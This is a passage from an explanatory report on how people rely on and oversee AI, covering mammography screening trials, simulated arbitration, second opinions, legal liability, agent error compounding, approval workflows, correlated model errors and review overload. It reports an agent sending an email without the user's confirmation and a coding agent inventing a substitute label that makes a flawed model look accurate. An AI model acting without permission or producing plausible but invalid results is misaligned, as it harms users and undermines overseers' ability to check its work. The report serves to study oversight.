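| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Two radiologists only | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

(The recalls in the table add up to 1,353, five more than the total in the paper's abstract. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

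Radiologists recalled women flagged only by the AI about one-third as often as women flagged by a single radiologist, yet found twice as many cancers among them. The trial analysis measured recalls, not trust, and the recalls don't prove that radiologists relied on the AI too little. Still, an editorial in *Radiology* (Grimm, 2025) was titled *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*, and Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, took the results to mean that radiologists are up to three times more likely to trust a person's opinion than an AI's.

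The 22% is the cancer rate among the 86 women whom radiologists chose to recall. As with the rejected prompts in PRAIM, the figure doesn't show how many of the other 1,800 women flagged only by the AI had cancer. If none did, the radiologists made excellent use of the AI's flags. Recalls after a single radiologist's flag could have a lower cancer rate simply because more of those mammograms looked moderately suspicious.

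Radiologists would have had to recall about 181 more women to recall 14.2% of the AI-only flags. If 3.4% of those women had cancer, the same rate as among women recalled after a single radiologist's flag, the radiologists would have found about six more cancers. Whether they were too strict depends on how many of the most suspicious cases they dismissed were cancer.

Dembrower and colleagues write that the results suggest "differential reliance" on the AI and on fellow radiologists. But according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they acknowledge that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. They plan to count interval cancers among the women who were not recalled, which will give better evidence of missed opportunities to detect cancer.

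Some of the additional cancers might also have been less dangerous. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that when researchers counted only invasive cancers, the rates were 13% for AI-only flags and 3.07% for flags from one radiologist. The gap was smaller but still about fourfold.

The table gives clearer evidence of how radiologists treated cases that the AI did not flag. They recalled 623 women whom only radiologists had flagged and found 18 cancers (2.9%). Among the 730 recalled women whom the AI had flagged, alone or with radiologists, they found 217 cancers (30%). The lack of an AI flag was therefore strong evidence against cancer, and radiologists may have given it too little weight. A 2.9% chance of cancer could still justify a recall, but these recalls made up almost half of the total and accounted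 for only 8% of the cancers found.

### Why simulated arbitration misleads

Many studies of AI in screening use old mammograms and have no one arbitrate the new disagreements. They assume what the arbitrators would have decided, and this assumption can determine the result.

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, simulated replacing the second reader with an AI on 275,900 past cases from the UK and Hungary. When the first reader and the AI disagreed, the simulation used the original arbitration decision, or the original second reader's opinion if there had been no arbitration.

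When both original readers cleared a woman but the AI flags her, the simulation uses the second reader's opinion and clears her, because her case never went to arbitration. Such a flag can't lead to a recall, even if an arbitrator would have found it convincing. The AI flagged 111 interval cancers, but only 27 counted as detected after the simulated arbitration. The same assumption also removes the AI's false alarms on these women, so it may overstate the arrangement's specificity.

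Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real arbitrators might respond differently to the AI. Many of the researchers worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which developed the AI.

Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, made the more optimistic assumption that radiologists would detect every interval cancer discussed at a consensus meeting. In their analysis of 122,969 Norwegian examinations, using the AI as one of two readers raised the share sent to consensus from 8.8% to 10.4%, or to 14.2% if the AI flagged more cases. These meetings would have discussed 77 or 100, respectively, of the 205 women who later had interval cancers. Larsen and colleagues describe the resulting fall in the interval cancer rate as a potential maximum.

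Their estimated recall rate, however, fell from 3.2% to 2.7% or 2.8% because the simulation counted only women whom radiologists had actually recalled and could not add recalls for women flagged only by the AI. The estimated rate therefore omits the extra recalls that would be needed to find the cancers in the best-case figure.

Warren and colleagues' arbitrators kept about 24% of the AI's correct flags on interval cancers, the same share as in Sharma and colleagues' simulation. The match is partly a coincidence, because past decisions determined the simulation's result, while the arbitrators looked at the images and could have decided otherwise. Arbitrators might accept flags more often from an AI that located cancers more accurately or used earlier images, but a simulation based on past decisions could not show that.

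### Adding a second opinion

An organization can also give the person a second opinion and let her decide. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested this in three online experiments where participants judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the predictions of an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews.

In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some people saw another worker's judgment alongside the AI's prediction on every review. Lu and colleagues had collected these judgments beforehand and chose workers who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews. Compared with people who saw only the AI's prediction, all three groups followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not differ significantly.

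With the workers who agreed most with the AI, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by about 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the net effect works out to a loss of about 1.6 points in accuracy. By the break-even formula used earlier for judging first, these second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 34% of the time.

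The second opinions were often wrong. Judging from the published agreement rates, the three groups of workers were right on about 72%, 52% and 42% of the reviews, so the last group did worse than guessing. Participants didn't know this. They relied on the AI less when a worker disagreed with it, but did not rely on it more when a worker agreed.

The experiment's results may also not apply to people who study a case carefully. Each review had 280 to 300 words, but the median participant spent only 176 seconds on the whole experiment, or less than nine seconds per review. Many participants could not have read the reviews in full and probably used the advice as a shortcut.

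In the second experiment, 516 people saw either no second opinion or one that supposedly came from another worker or another AI. Lu and colleagues used the same set of judgments for both labels. The label had no significant effect on how much participants relied on the original AI, but how often the second opinion disagreed with it did have an effect. These participants were laypeople judging movie reviews, and radiologists may respond to labels differently. Still, the result shows that people can reject an AI's answer because of a conflicting opinion, whether that opinion is attributed to a person or an AI.

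The third experiment let participants request a second opinion, but only 75 did. Among the 31 who requested opinions from the workers who agreed most with the AI, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people without that option, and underreliance did not rise significantly. This evidence is promising but weak, because participants chose whether to make a request, and matching on characteristics such as age and education may not remove all the differences between the groups. Across everyone who had the option, underreliance still rose and accuracy did not improve.

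Letting people request a second opinion works best if they do so mainly when the AI is wrong. These participants requested one only slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Those with access to the workers who agreed most requested an opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. Lu and colleagues suggest that a system could instead offer a second opinion when the AI's confidence is low, which again requires that confidence to be well calibrated.

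### Legal liability for overruling the AI

Fear of a lawsuit can change what a doctor does without changing her trust in the AI. In the earlier deferral example, a missed cancer costs $1,000 and an unnecessary recall $500, so recalling a woman is worthwhile if her chance of cancer exceeds one in three. If overruling a correct AI flag costs the doctor another $4,000 in expected legal consequences, the threshold for a flagged woman falls to one in eleven. The doctor will then accept more flags, including wrong ones.

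This effect depends partly on whether anyone can later see what the AI flagged. In a commentary, The ICE Community discusses an experiment that compared saving the AI's findings with deleting them. The Community warns that a lawyer could use a saved finding to ask why the doctor ignored it, and argues that suggestions should disappear if the doctor rejects them. This is an argument about incentives, not evidence of how courts decide such cases. In *AI for Radiology*, Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026) also treat the storage of AI results as both a legal and a technical question.

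Deleting rejected flags would make it impossible to learn from them. Warren and colleagues could examine the 93 wrongly overruled cases only because they had a record of the AI's marks and the women's later diagnoses. A hospital could keep such a record separate from the patient's report and use it to check the AI and train arbitrators. Local law would determine whether doctors could still be required to produce it in court.

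Legal pressure may also limit how far Warren and colleagues' results apply to ordinary practice. Their arbitrators could dismiss a flag without risking a lawsuit, because their decisions did not affect patients. In a working clinic, the same arbitrators might accept more of the AI's flags, finding some cancers earlier but also recalling more healthy women.

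## What changes when the AI carries out long tasks and not single judgments?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor. It carries out tasks with many steps that depend on each other. To book a trip, for example, it might choose flights and then find a hotel for the same dates. If it gets the dates wrong, the hotel booking will be wrong too, even if the agent does that step perfectly. Some steps, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. The result may be a long report or a computer program, which takes much longer to check than a yes-or-no answer.

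### How small errors add up

If each of a task's n steps is right with probability p, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, the whole task is right with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps that are each 99% reliable, this is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

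A person who watches the agent work sees it succeed at 99 steps out of 100. If she expects the same success rate for whole tasks, she will overestimate that rate by 17 percentage points.

Real errors are often not independent. Suppose the agent makes errors only on an unusually hard 5% of tasks, where it gets one step in five wrong. It still gets 99% of all steps right, but it completes about 95% of tasks correctly rather than 82%. Agents can also correct some of their own mistakes. The 82% figure therefore illustrates how errors compound, but it doesn't predict how any particular agent will perform.

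Checking every step helps only if the checker rarely makes a correct step wrong. If a person catches half of the agent's errors, each step's reliability rises to 99.5% and the 20-step task's to 90%. But if she also makes one correct step in 100 wrong, the task's reliability falls to 74%, lower than with no checking. Even rare bad edits do a lot of damage because there are 99 correct steps for every wrong one.

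### Approving the plan and then each step

In a sequential arrangement, a person can approve the agent's plan before the agent starts and then approve each action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of approval with 248 online participants and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. The agent did six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. Three of its plans were correct and three had flaws. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither.

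Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. All four groups scored about 50%, the same as someone who trusted all six original plans. The published figures imply that participants with no control over the agent trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. The researchers suggest that the flawed plans were convincing because they were clear and well organized.

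This measure has a problem because the question was about the outcome but the score depended on the plan. In the group with no control, the agent completed the credit card task 78% of the time despite a flawed plan, and the trip task only 6% of the time despite a correct one. A participant who trusted the first plan and distrusted the second would have predicted the outcomes well but been scored as wrong both times.

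Neither kind of approval made a significant difference to the overall share of tasks completed correctly:

| | Agent acts alone | Person approves each action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan stays as it is | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

These averages combine tasks with different results. The plan for a currency exchange put two trades into one step, so the agent made only one of them. The agent failed every time when participants couldn't edit the plan, and succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases when they could. The plan for the alarm was already correct, and letting participants edit it lowered the success rate from about 92% to 78%. Having participants approve each action clearly helped only with the trip, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approval raised the success rate on that task from about 5% to over 20%.

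Approving a good plan did not guarantee success either, since about a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan failed. Participants who had to edit plans or approve actions reported a higher mental load and less confidence. Current agents are far more capable than this one, so the success rates are out of date. But a better agent's plans would have fewer flaws, so a larger share of people's edits would be to plans that were already correct.

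He and colleagues propose letting the agent simulate the task first, so that a person can review the results before deciding whether to step in. This would be especially useful before a payment or another irreversible action.

### Handing over whole tasks

In a parallel split, the person hands the agent a whole task and sees only the result. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates do this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. After each of five tasks, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5:

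| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent less with the email than with the submission check, although a mistake in the check could have harmed them more. Pochampally and colleagues think the main reason is that an email can't be undone and someone else sees it. In the submission check, the agent only identified the file, and the student could still verify it. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differed in other ways too. Students also rated the email as the least successful result, which may explain the lower trust.

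When asked what was most confusing or risky about the email task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the message without asking for confirmation. One had told it to send the email but still wanted to review it first. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when people are unhappy that an agent acted without their permission, even if it did the work well. A person can therefore trust an agent's competence and still want to approve what it does.

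As with deferral, the value of asking a person depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose the student would not have sent 2% of an agent's emails, and each of those does $50 worth of harm. Sending emails unchecked costs an average of $1 each, while a 30-second check costs 25 cents if her time is worth $30 an hour. If the agent puts 2% of files in the wrong folder and each takes $1 worth of time to move, the average cost is only 2 cents per file, so asking her about every file would waste her time.

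Pochampally and colleagues describe trust as "calibrated per task", but they compared it with the students' impressions of success rather than a separate measure of the agent's reliability. The study therefore shows that trust varied between tasks, but not whether it was accurate. It also measured students' wishes rather than their behavior, in a small sample from one university.

People may also be unable to judge the finished work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes with a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions stated that the data didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the agent tended to invent a substitute for this missing information and then predict it from the same data it had used to create it. For example,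 it might label everyone who works long hours as a likely leaver, then find that long hours predict leaving. Such a model appears very accurate but provides no information about who actually leaves.

Of the models that 15 participants produced, 11 had this flaw. None of the 11 people who made them noticed it, including four with relevant expertise. Participants who reported more trust in AI before the session were more confident in their output (correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid.

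Participants who stayed more involved understood their work better but finished less of it. The seven who understood their work best completed 30% of it on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 the researchers could assess. Seven of the 12 novices stayed less involved than they had said they would, so asking people how much they delegate is a poor way to measure reliance. These findings come from 20 people at one company doing one task under time pressure, so Ma and colleagues present them as hypotheses for larger studies.

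Two participants tried to have AI check the work. One had agents critique each other, and the other asked the agent whether the result met the requirements. Both ended up with complete notebooks that contained the flaw.

### Asking a second model

A different AI model that repeats or reviews the work would provide a more independent check. At 99% reliability per step, an agent fails on about 182 of 1,000 twenty-step tasks. If a second model fails equally often but independently, both fail on only 33. But *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tested several models on 500 calculation problems, reports correlations between their results of about 0.38 to 0.65. By the error-correlation formula given earlier, both models would fail on about 90 tasks at a correlation of 0.38 and 130 at 0.65. Models' failures may be more or less correlated on long tasks than on calculations, but the example shows how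 much the choice of second model can matter.

When two models are both wrong but give different answers, comparing the answers can still reveal a problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This was more common among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. A company that pairs the two most accurate models may therefore get fewer errors from each, but comparing their answers may reveal a smaller share of those errors.

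*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, 15 models each right only 70% of the time would have a correct majority on 95% of questions. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user would need some other way to tell which one was right.

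Some of this overlap may come from tempting wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each pair of models with a baseline that reflects how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question match.

People's errors seem to be less correlated than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It cites earlier research showing that human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally good forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 removes only about 15% of the variance in their errors, compared with 53% at a correlation of 0.2. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and the human figures come from different questions.

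Long outputs are harder to compare than forecasts, because two good reports or programs can look quite different, so it may be more practical to have the second model review the first one's work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. The low overlap between people and AIs suggests that adding a person to an AI reviewer brings in more new criticisms than adding a second AI. But it also means that each reviewer misses most of what the other finds, so a person and an AI together could still miss a serious flaw.

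### When people can't keep up with reviewing

AI can produce work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at a software company, using records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect.

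By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The typical request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

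These figures imply that the number of requests with a human comment still rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. But the number of requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show which.

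The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that reversals can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. The study covers one company with unusually generous AI budgets, and developers chose when to start using AI, so results may differ elsewhere.

### Deciding which answers to release without review

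If people can't review everything, an organization needs a way to decide what to release unreviewed. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, propose a method for workflows where one AI component, the generator, writes an answer and another, the verifier, scores it. If the score is too low, the generator tries again. The method extends deferral to work with several attempts, and sets the rule as follows:

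1. The organization chooses the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, several possible pass marks for the verifier and a maximum number of attempts.
2. It runs the workflow on pilot tasks, using a randomly chosen pass mark for each. Whenever an answer passes, a human expert judges whether it is right.
3. For each combination of pass mark and attempt limit, it counts the answers that the AI would have released and the errors among them.
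4. It approves a combination only if there are too few errors to be plausibly explained by luck.
5. It uses the approved combination that releases the most answers and sends all other tasks to experts. If it can't approve any combination, experts do everything.

Suppose the error limit is 5% and the expert finds one error in 100 released answers. If the workflow's true error rate were 5%, a sample of 100 would contain at most one error only 3.7% of the time, so this result is fairly good evidence that the real rate is lower. But an organization that tests 20 combinations is more likely to find one that passes by chance. With a single combination, 59 answers without an error would be enough for 95% confidence. With 20, the simplest correction for multiple tests raises this to 117 answers per combination. Cho and Sun use a more efficient correction.

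The verifier's scores can't replace the expert, partly because extra attempts give wrong answers more chances to pass. Suppose the generator always gets a task wrong, and the verifier has a 10% chance of passing each wrong answer. If the scores are independent, the chance that it passes at least one wrong answer rises from 10% with one attempt to 41% with five.

Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5%. As expert evaluations accumulated, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, which still left experts to handle about three-quarters of the tasks. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released answers after consistently high verifier scores, either exceeded the error limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

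The closer the AI's error rate is to the limit, the more evaluations the organization needs. If the limit is 5%, approving a workflow with a 4% error rate takes very roughly 16 times as many evaluations as approving one with a 1% error rate. As with an audit, a new model or a different mix of tasks requires a new pilot.

If the experts overlook a flaw, as 11 of Ma and colleagues' participants did, the method will count flawed answers as correct. It also controls only the errors in released answers, not what an agent does while producing them. If the agent sends an email while working on a task, rejecting its final answer won't undo that.
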